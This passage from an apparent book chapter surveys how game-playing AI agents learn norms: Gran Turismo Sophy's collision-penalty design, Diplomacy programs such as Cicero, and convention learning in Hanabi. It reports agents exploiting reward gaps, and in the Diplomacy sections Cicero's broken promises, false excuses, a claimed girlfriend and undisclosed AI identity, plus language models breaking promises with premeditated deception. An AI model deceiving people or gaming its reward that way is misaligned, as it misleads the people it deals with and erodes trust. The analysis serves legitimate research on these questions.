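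The more accurate rule produced worse manners because it left some collisions unpenalized. Penalizing all contact is unfair to an innocent driver, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid every collision. If a rule based on fault wrongly clears the agent in some situation, training will reward the agent for getting into that situation again. Such a rule may match stewards' judgments about the collisions people usually have and still fail on the ones an agent has learned to produce. Reddy Mack, the baseball player who obstructed a catcher after he had stopped being a base runner, exploited the same kind of gap in a written rule.

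### Three penalties added together

In the week before the July race, Sony's team changed the reward again. They combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for especially bad collisions, then trained and tested a new batch of agents. The total penalty at each step has the form

*aC* + *b* Σ‖**v** − **v**ᵢ‖² + *uU*

*C* is 1 if Sophy is touching another car and 0 otherwise. The middle term penalizes rear-ending. For each car ahead that Sophy is touching, it squares the difference between Sophy's velocity **v** and the other car's velocity **v**ᵢ. *U* is 1 for an "unsporting" collision and 0 otherwise. The weights *a*, *b* and *u* set the size of each penalty.

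The penalty for unsporting collisions applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the track used for the 24 Hours of Le Mans. Cars there can exceed 300 kilometres per hour, which makes collisions hard to avoid. Raising the penalty for any contact had made the agent very timid. A collision counted as unsporting if Sophy rear-ended or sideswiped a car on a straight. A collision in a curve also counted, unless the other car had hit Sophy from behind.

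The table below uses invented weights of *a* = 5, *b* = 0.5 and *u* = 10. Speeds are in metres per second, and each contact lasts one step (a tenth of a second).

| Collision on a straight | Any contact | Rear-end | Unsporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car hits Sophy from behind | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sophy sideswipes a car slightly behind it | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Sophy hits the car ahead while going 2 faster | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 |
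| Sophy hits the car ahead while going 10 faster | 5 | 50 | 10 | 65 |

Squaring the difference in speed makes the penalty for ramming much larger than the penalty for a light tap. On tracks without the unsporting penalty, the penalties would total 5, 5, 7 and 55, so Sophy would be penalized no more for a brief sideswipe than for a collision caused by someone else's mistake.

The small penalty for any contact closes the loopholes. Suppose Sophy can gain 20 points by pushing a rival sideways off the track. If the reward penalized only rear-ending, Sophy would lose nothing for the push. With a penalty of 5 points per step of contact, Sophy loses 25 points for a push that lasts half a second, or five steps, which outweighs the gain. For a push that lasts three tenths of a second, Sophy loses only 15 and still gains 5 points overall. The penalty weights therefore have to be large enough to deter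 successful pushes, but not so large that Sophy goes back to pulling over.

When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

The first agents became timid when penalized for any contact, but the later ones stayed competitive. Sony AI attributes this partly to better driving. An early design measured the distance to other cars along a limited number of lines, which left blind spots and didn't directly show whether a car was slowing down. The final version received the position, velocity and acceleration of each nearby car. An agent that can predict its rivals' movements can race closer to them at the same risk of contact, so it has less reason to give way.

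### How training opponents affect manners

The other improvement was the choice of training opponents. Self-play alone worked badly because people drive less precisely than Sophy. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has only followed copies of itself will run into the back of that person's car. Unlike a bad move in Go, which helps the opponent, a driver's mistake in racing can earn the other driver a penalty.

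To compare three groups of training opponents, Sony's team trained five agents from scratch against each. One group contained only the game's built-in drivers, which are relatively slow. Another contained earlier agents that tended to cause accidents. The third was the mixture used for Sophy's October race, made up of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents.

The researchers then raced teams of four against four copies of the October version of Sophy on the Sarthe track, averaging the results over ten seven-lap races. Finishers scored 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so an average team score of 19.5 was a tie. The researchers also counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of how many penalties a team might have deserved.

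Agents trained with the mixture did best on both measures. Those trained only with built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. Wurman and colleagues write that these agents learned to be too aggressive, while Sony AI says the agents' opponents were too alike for them to learn to race anyone else. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of collisions, because an unskilled driver and an aggressive one may hit the same number of cars.

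The agents trained with aggressive opponents avoided other cars and were not very competitive. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness". It happens because the agents are penalised for any contact, regardless of fault. Suppose driving alongside a polite opponent leads to contact one time in thirty, and driving alongside an aggressive one leads to contact one time in three. The agent's expected penalty is ten times as high with the aggressive opponent, even if it drives the same way. It learns to keep its distance, and may give way to polite drivers too.

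An agent's etiquette depends on its training opponents as well as its reward function. Sony's team chose Sophy's opponents by hand, and by including well-behaved ones they brought their own judgement of good conduct into its training.

### The races of July and October 2021

In both events, four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers raced as a team against four copies of Sophy. The human team won in July by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning, while the humans received one infraction.

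Sophy was also still too timid at times. In their replies to the referees, Wurman and colleagues say that at one point on the Sarthe track it slowed down and moved over to let a human driver pass. The same version of Sophy hit other cars too often and gave way too readily, so making it more or less aggressive overall would have helped with one fault and probably made the other worse.

Sony's team then enlarged the network, improved the training scenarios and opponents, and made small changes to the reward. Sophy won the October rematch by 104 points to 52, taking first and second place in all three races. It was clearly faster and better at passing, but the stewards' decisions don't show that it had become more polite. In the Sarthe race alone, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. These are too few decisions to show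 whether Sophy or the human team raced more fairly.

The start at Sarthe was especially difficult. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first chicane, a tight sequence of bends, fairly smoothly, but there was always a good deal of bumping when people took part. The team tried many reward functions before finding a version whose starts the test drivers accepted. In October, Sophy used this version for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the copy that started in first place collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last before going on to win.

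After the July event, Miyazono said he felt "a kind of friendly rivalry" with Sophy. Sony published the comment, so it may not represent all the drivers' views. Still, at least one opponent seems to have treated Sophy as a fellow competitor.

### How much of the norm Sophy learned

People also decided which agents would race. The team saved thousands of versions of the agent during training and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time spent off the track. A committee then reviewed rankings, graphs and videos to find the most competitive and best-behaved versions. These raced each other, and the finalists then raced Polyphony's test drivers, whose opinions influenced the final choice.

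A referee objected that human guidance had gone into almost every part of the system, which did not fit the idea of an agent that learns only by interacting with its environment. Wurman and colleagues answered that human judgement was necessary because sportsmanship is imprecise, and that other AI systems that must respect social norms will also need human involvement. The referee is right that Sophy didn't discover racing etiquette by itself. But for a fair race against people, it matters more whether the stewards and drivers accepted its conduct, and on the whole they did.

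Human selection explains only part of Sophy's good behaviour. In the experiment with three groups of opponents, the researchers used the last version from each training run instead of picking the best, and agents trained with the mixture still did better than the others.

Blocking is a clearer example of a norm that Sophy's reward did not fully cover and people had to judge. Polyphony's drivers had complained about blocking before the July race, but none of the three penalties applies when a block forces a rival to brake without contact. The reward for passing even encouraged defence, because it took away points when an opponent gained ground. Only the people who watched the races and drove in them could reject an agent for blocking unfairly.

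Sophy's etiquette was also narrow. The team trained it for three combinations of car and track, with separate reward weights for each track. Its policy was fixed during a race, so it could not learn from a steward's penalty, though other systems can learn from sanctions. If the norms had changed, Sophy, like the chess program Allie, would have kept to the old ones until someone retrained it.

### Racing agents since Sophy

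People can now race Sophy in the commercial game Gran Turismo 7. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes it as a specialist driving policy and notes that version 2.1 also works in selected custom races.

Sony's researchers have since developed a way for users to choose how aggressively such an agent drives. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) give the agent two extra numbers that set the size of a penalty zone around each opponent. The agent trains with many values, so a user can change them later without retraining it. Unlike a difficulty setting, these numbers change how much room the agent leaves opponents. The paper's two Gran Turismo experiments measured tyre wear and fuel use, so they don't show which settings drivers would consider fair.

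Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, trained an agent that drives from camera images and the car's own sensors. Its reward, based largely on Sophy's, gives 3 points for each metre gained on a nearby opponent and deducts a fixed 6 points for each step of contact, plus any extra penalty for the difference in speed. One step of contact therefore cancels at least a two-metre gain on one rival. Lee and colleagues measured sportsmanship by the total time the agent spent touching other cars, which is easy to record but counts against a driver who is hit as much as against the one who hits them.

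Language models can now write the reward functions used to train racing agents. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked one to write rewards for an agent that would win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model used videos and race data to choose the best agent, and one of the researchers then commented on that agent's driving to guide the next round.

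An agent passed the test of good conduct if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents. All ten runs with human comments passed, but only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments. Three of the runs with human comments also finished higher than Sophy on average. The opponents were the game's built-in drivers, so the test doesn't show how the agents would treat people, and it wouldn't detect blocking without contact.

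Ma and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents according to the same instruction. The people agreed with each other 78.5 per cent of the time, and the model that chose the agents agreed with them 74.1 per cent of the time. The comparisons covered both speed and sportsmanship, so some of the disagreement may have been about which mattered more.

By then, Sophy's standard reward again included what Ma and colleagues call a complex penalty that "tries to determine collision fault". It also kept a fixed penalty for any contact, so Sophy would still lose some reward for a collision if the first penalty wrongly cleared it of fault.

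*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) argues that work on autonomous racing has largely overlooked sportsmanship, and proposes a system that considers sportsmanship rules when planning a car's intentions and path. One rule forbids deliberately cutting in to make an attacking driver brake or risk a collision. This covers a kind of blocking that Sophy's collision penalties missed, although someone still has to decide what counts as deliberate.

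Full-size autonomous race cars show the same timidity as Sophy's early versions. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that in the A2RL racing series, an autonomous car keeps a safe distance when a human driver approaches. The human can exploit this by moving early onto the line the autonomous car would have used. A real crash is dangerous and expensive, so designers have better reasons for caution there than in a video game.

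The choice of training opponents still matters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that had trained together raced through a series of gates without colliding. But when an agent raced against copies of itself, only about 60 per cent of the racers finished. Apparently each agent had learned its own part in a shared convention, so copies of one agent all tried to play the same part. Agents that trained against varied opponents remained reliable with different combinations of racers.

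## Diplomacy programs that stay close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, players need their rivals' help, and whether they get it depends on unwritten expectations about support, revenge and betrayal. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta built a series of Diplomacy programs that searched for good moves while staying close to how people play.

### Promises that bind nobody

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Experienced players often block each other and agree to a draw. One common scoring system then divides the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player holds, so a player with 12 centres gets four times as many points as a player with six.

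Each turn starts with private talks between pairs of players. Everyone then writes secret orders for their units, and all the orders take effect at once. According to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), each unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the stronger side wins a fight. A player can support another player's unit, so much of the negotiation is about who will support whom. Promises are not binding, and players find out whether an ally kept one only when they see the orders.

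*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as "a mix of teamwork and betrayal". The rules allow a surprise attack on an ally, called a stab, at any time, but a player who lies too often runs out of allies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's program Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that lying has to be rare to be effective, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust you.

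In the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, players can't talk, so they communicate through their moves. Zijlstra says entering a neighbour's home centre early often looks like an act of war. Supporting a neighbour's unit that needs no help has no tactical purpose, and players read it as an offer to work together.

### Why self-play produces bad allies

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. That guarantee doesn't hold when several players can cooperate. A strategy may succeed in self-play only because copies of the program respond to it in a particular way, and people may respond differently.

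For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a surprise attack gains the attacker 5 points if the victim then plays for its own best score, but loses the attacker 10 if the victim spends the rest of the game on revenge. Copies of a program that maximises its own score won't take revenge unless that raises their own scores, so in self-play the attack reliably gains 5 points. Against people, it loses points on average if more than a third of victims seek revenge.

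Meta's program DORA learned by self-play without human data and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the full game, DORA did very well with copies of itself and poorly with other players. One expert who reviewed its games said it didn't seem to "understand or account for vindictiveness". When DORA played Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another expert said it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it.

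Starting self-play from a model of human play helped, but the program still drifted away from human habits as training went on.

### Putting a price on unusual moves

A program that only imitates people doesn't drift, but it plays weakly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. An imitation model gives the probability *τ*(*a*) that a person would choose action *a*, and the program estimates the action's value, *Q*(*a*). It then looks for its own probabilities *π*(*a*) that maximise

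Σ *π*(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*))

The first sum is the program's expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program's probabilities are from the human ones and is zero when they are the same. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that the following quantity must be the same for every action:

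*Q*(*a*) − λ log(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)) − λ

Solving for *π*(*a*) gives

*π*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

The program therefore multiplies each action's human probability by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose people choose a move worth 0 90 per cent of the time and a move worth 0.5 the other 10 per cent. If λ is 0.5, the moves' weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, so the program chooses the second move about 23 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.1, the second weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵, or about 14.8, and the program chooses that move about 94 per cent of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.23.

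The formula's penalty depends on how rarely people choose an action, not on why they avoid it. A brilliant move that few people think of carries the same penalty as a betrayal that equally few would commit. The program will commit the betrayal if the gain is large enough, just as Gran Turismo Sophy would accept a collision penalty for a big enough advantage. The formula rules out only actions with a human probability of zero.

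In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do, so the program repeatedly updates its prediction for every player. It assumes that each of them also wants a good result and is penalized for unusual moves.

Jacob and colleagues tested how well the method predicted orders in 226 human games, and how it scored over 700 games against six copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat the same kind of search without the penalty for departing from human play, by about 5 per cent on score and 6 per cent on prediction. A small penalty thus made the program stronger against human-like opponents. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders.

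### Diplodocus among people

Meta's next no-press program, Diplodocus, used this method throughout self-play, so it could learn what a position is worth when the players keep playing roughly as people do. It also allowed for differences between players by using several values of λ, some tying a player closely to human habits and others hardly at all.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one of the players was a program but not which. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games:

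| Program | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play held more loosely to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned the best reply to a model of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3 per cent. The averages for the programs have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these errors.

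Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games without knowing which program had played. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when it could easily have stabbed them. Another would least like to work with it because it seemed "very much in it for itself". They had reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. The expert who disliked Diplodocus-High preferred Diplodocus-Low partly because its changes of alliance looked predictable and possibly exploitable.

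BRBot learned human players' signals but not when to use them. One expert said it was "hyperactively" trying to signal cooperation to every other player, so the signals carried no information, and it still betrayed them when it had the chance.

Diplodocus used the human model mainly to predict other players, and applied almost no penalty to its own unusual moves. After the first turn, it chose its moves with λ at 0.0001. At that setting, a move that people choose 20,000 times less often than another needs an expected score only about 0.001 higher to offset the penalty. The main limit on unusual moves was that the program compared at most 30 likely actions, which came from a network trained to stay near human play. It had much more reason to respect human expectations when it predicted that violating them would lower its score.

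Zijlstra describes a game in which this difference mattered. He was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of his home centres. It then built fleets, which suggested it was not planning to attack him, and repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it. When he started to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It could use the convention for offering friendship well enough to convince an expert, but its objective did not require it to follow through on the offer.

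### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

Meta presented Cicero, which played the full game with conversation, in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained its language model on human games containing 12.9 million messages (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A model that only imitated these messages might propose an alliance while the planning software prepared an attack. To prevent this, they made each message depend on an "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing.

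The human messages weren't labelled with intents, so the researchers had to infer them. They used a lie detector to select situations in which players seemed truthful about their orders, and trained a model on these to predict both players' moves from their conversation. This model then labelled every message in the data with the moves the message implied, and the language model learned to write messages that fit a given label.

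During a game, the planning software supplied the intent label. For the current turn, the label contained the move Cicero actually planned to make and, of the moves the other player seemed likely to make, the one that was best for Cicero. Experts judged 93 per cent of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 per cent when the language model was given the state of the game but not the intent.

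Several filters then checked each message. One removed messages that contradicted the intent, and caught 65 per cent of them in a test. Another estimated how the other players would react and removed messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. This stopped Cicero from warning players it planned to attack, since an honest message would help them defend.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second.

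Cicero made its messages match its plans, but it had only a weak reason to make its later moves match its messages. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. It chose the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + λ log *τ*(*a*)

with λ at 0.003. Here *τ*(*a*) took the conversation into account, so a promise mattered to the extent that people who say such things usually act on them. Suppose 95 per cent of people would keep a certain promise and 5 per cent would break it. Breaking it would cost Cicero 0.003 × log(0.95/0.05), or about 0.009. It would therefore break the promise to gain one percentage point of the score. Cicero also didn't model how its messages would affect its relationships later in the game, which is the main reason Zijlstra gives for lying sparingly.

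### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Cicero's designers wrote that they had achieved human-level play by controlling its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) replied that Cicero broke deals, told outright lies and engaged in "premeditated deception", meaning that it made commitments it never intended to keep. The paper's main example is a game that Cicero won as France, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. It also describes Cicero breaking an agreement by attacking Russia, and pretending to have a girlfriend.

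Cicero's design helps explain how it could mislead other players. Its filter missed about a third of the messages that contradicted its intent. Its promises about later turns were based on moves from an imitation model, not on its own plans. The design also had no check on whether a remark about a girlfriend was true, because the remark implied no moves.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) distinguishes between a broken commitment and a lie. If Germany promises to move to Sweden and attacks Norway instead, it has broken a commitment, but it has lied only if it didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it. Cicero's messages and final orders are enough to prove that it broke promises, but to prove that it lied, a critic would also need to know what it was planning when it sent each message, since it may have changed its plan afterwards.

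Zijlstra's account in *AI Finds A Way* shows how Cicero could mislead people while obeying its designers' restrictions. When it planned something that a player would dislike, the filter blocked every honest message, so Cicero sent nothing. It often opened the next turn with "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero used it only once with the same player. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a very similar lie, in which a player covers up a broken commitment by claiming to have entered an order wrongly.

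*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) accepts that Cicero's designers aimed for honesty, but classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe. This seems the better test for those players, who could be misled whatever the designers intended. The designers' claim about its honesty is fair if it means only that Cicero usually described its current plans accurately when it described them at all, since players could not rely on its promises or take its silence as innocent.

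### Which norm applies?

Cicero's defenders can reply that betrayal is part of Diplomacy. Every player knows that promises aren't binding, and the designers call dishonesty commonplace in the game. In Fred D'Agostino's terms, the game's ethos permits betrayal. A player who betrays an ally at the right moment may provoke admiration as well as revenge, and it would be odd to hold a program to a stricter standard than its opponents.

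This is a good defence of the stabs, and probably of lies about where an army will go. It works less well for claims about the player, because people who agree to a game of bluff have not obviously agreed to be bluffed about whether their opponent is human. The website told users that it had taken part in AI research and that some types of game allowed AI players, but Cicero's opponents weren't explicitly told that they were facing an AI until the research was over.

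Secrecy had a practical purpose, since players who could identify the program might have joined forces to eliminate it. But the Diplodocus tournament's organizers dealt with this by telling players that one of them was a program without revealing which. Cicero's designers could have done the same, though players might then have spent more of their conversations trying to find the program.

The reply also doesn't apply to a program that uses the same habits outside the game. Someone who negotiates a rental contract hasn't agreed that promises are worthless, and a false excuse about a missed message would be an ordinary lie. Cicero couldn't easily carry its habits into such a negotiation, because its plans consisted of Diplomacy moves. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that Cicero's method could still transfer, since other programs could also base messages on a plan and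 filter out those that reveal hostile intentions. A program trained on Diplomacy records learns how often players keep their word in Diplomacy, but it can't learn from those records where that standard stops applying.

### Language models play without special training

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without training on game records. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in words, lists the legal moves and lets the models exchange messages. The model being tested always played France against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small.

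Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models kept their promises, using eight games for each. One copy of the language model GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises on average, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2 broke 51.2 per cent, the highest. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

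| Share of promises broken | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini did, mainly because it broke promises to leave others alone far more often. The two models were similarly unreliable about attacks and support. Kimi K2 also made many more promises of joint attacks, but this explains little of the difference. If it had made each type of promise as often as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 per cent of them.

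Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom. Incompetence could also explain part of the pattern. A promise of support requires a precise order, which general-purpose models often get wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. The judgments were also uncertain, since three runs of GPT-4o at different settings agreed on only 84 per cent of a sample of messages, and human players might not have agreed with them. Without a rate for people under the same conditions, we can't tell whether 35 or 51 per cent is unusually high for Diplomacy.

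The later figures don't show that breaking promises improves a model's score, although Every's article about an earlier set of games said that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". Kimi K2 scored 40.6 in the main test and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral Small broke nearly half of its promises and scored only 31.1. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 41.2, and stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew.

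In games without conversation, o3 beat Kimi K2's score by 3.1 points. With conversation, it led by only 0.65 points, and that smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from friendly powers. Conversation can also interfere with planning. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found signs of this in o1, an earlier OpenAI model, though DeepSeek-R1 played about as well with negotiation as without it.

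Experiments with simpler games suggest that language models don't share a standard for promises. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plans showed that more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements were premeditated. Cicero's message records lack such evidence. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. When they played together, this difference led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

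## Joining partners' conventions in cooperative games

Partners who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. Two people trying to pass each other in a narrow corridor will do so smoothly if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they will bump into each other if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Since either side would work, keeping right is a convention in David Lewis's sense.

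Suppose two people approaching each other each get 1 point if they pass smoothly and 0 if they bump. An agent that keeps right with probability *p* practises with a copy of itself. Keeping right then earns *p* on average and keeping left earns 1 − *p*, so training strengthens whichever habit is already stronger. If *p* starts at random at 0.51, the agent ends up always keeping right, while a start at 0.49 leads it to always keep left. It scores perfectly in training either way, but if it then joins a town where everyone keeps right, there is an even chance that it learned the wrong side.

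### Adding a few observations to self-play

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) found the same split in simulated traffic. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents scored much worse when placed in a group with the opposite habit. The collision penalty had to grow gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could learn never to move, much as an early version of Gran Turismo Sophy pulled over.

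Their remedy is to show the agent a small sample of what the group does. Each observation consists of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a member of the group took in it. During self-play, the agent then maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log *π*(*a*|*s*)

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent would have done the same, and the sum covers all the observations. The number λ sets how much the observations count.

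Suppose that in the corridor, *p* starts at 0.3, λ is 1, and the agent has seen one person keep right. The reward pushes *p* down with a slope of 2*p* − 1, or −0.4, while the observation pushes it up with a slope of 1/*p*, or about 3.3. The total slope is positive for every value of *p*, so one observation is enough for the agent to learn to keep right, whatever the starting value of *p*.

Simple copying would work just as well in a corridor, but not in traffic, where an agent also has to navigate and avoid collisions. The agent can learn those skills from the reward and needs observations only to choose between conventions, so even a few help a lot. Diplomacy programs that stay close to human play also combine reward with human data, but they need enough games to model how people play.

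Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a theorem about a simpler procedure, in which two players start with arbitrary policies and take turns switching to the best reply to each other. Observations are used only at the start, to replace the policies' actions in the observed situations. The theorem covers games in which this process always converges and a player who moves closer to a convention never gives the partner a reason to move away from it. In such games, starting policies that would have reached the group's convention still reach it when observations are added, and at least one possible observation lets starting policies that would have missed the convention reach it.

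For example, suppose a route runs through five corridors, and changing sides is so awkward that the best reply is to stay on whichever side the partner uses in most of them. If the agent's policy starts by keeping right in only two corridors, both players end up keeping left everywhere. But if the agent sees a resident keep right in one of the other three, its policy now keeps right in three corridors, and both players end up on the right. Seeing a resident keep right in one of the first two corridors changes nothing.

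The general proof is similar. It starts with a policy that leads to the wrong convention and changes it to the group's action in one situation at a time. By the end, the policy matches the group's completely, so one of the changes must have switched the outcome to the group's convention. Observing the group's action in that situation would have had the same effect.

The experiments used the formula above because a neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each situation, which an observed action could simply replace. In theory, keeping the extra term throughout training can create a false convention. For example, if five agents earn points for matching each other and one of them has to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them gains by switching alone. Reducing λ to zero over time avoids this problem, although a constant λ didn't cause it in the experiments.

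In the traffic game, training with 20 observations, two for each agent, was enough to get the agents to drive on the right side of the road. Agents trained only to copy those observations, without any reward, drove poorly.

A second game had a speaker who knew which of three landmarks was the goal and a listener who had to go there. The speaker could send any of 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes with one symbol per landmark. Agents from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. A speaker could learn the code by copying, since it only had to match three goals to three symbols. A listener also had to learn to move, and copying failed badly for that role even with hundreds of observations. Combining self-play with a fairly small number of observations worked for both roles.

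The third game was a stag hunt, in which two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. In a single-choice version, hunting earns more on average than collecting plants only if the partner also hunts more than one time in five, which rarely happens early in training. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often did learn to hunt, and they scored higher with a hunting partner than two agents trained together by ordinary self-play.

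This method suits conventions because it assumes that each member of the group is already doing what is best given what the others do. It would not reliably teach an agent to resign. In the earlier example of two players who meet often, each gains by playing on, whatever the other does, so the reward would favor playing on while the observations would favor resigning. If λ then fell to zero, the agent would go back to playing on.

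### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card it places, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of their cards are a particular colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

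Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so experienced players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. A hint that a card is red may also mean "play it now". Partners have to agree on such meanings, but agents trained through self-play share them only with copies of themselves. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of separately trained agents scored only slightly more than zero.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a code. One agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a separately trained partner took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

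"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" illustrates its solution with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without talking and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine because it pays more, but two agents trained separately will choose the same one only a ninth of the time and earn 0.11 on average. Both would earn 0.9 by choosing the odd lever, the only one they can pick out without agreeing beforehand.

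Other-play trains agents to make choices like this. In each practice game of Hanabi, the software shuffles the names of the colours separately for each agent, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. Formally, the agent looks for a policy *π* that maximises the average of

*J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*))

over all the possible relabellings *φ*, where *J* is the team's expected score. A code that gives blue a special meaning now works only when blue happens to keep its name, about one game in five, so training abandons it. The software can't shuffle the numbers, because players have to place the cards in order.

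The effect on scores was large:

| Training method | Score with own copies | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard. It encourages the agent to act on facts about the cards, and it helped a good deal even without other-play.

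Other-play doesn't remove every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint a card's number when they want their partner to play it, and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour.

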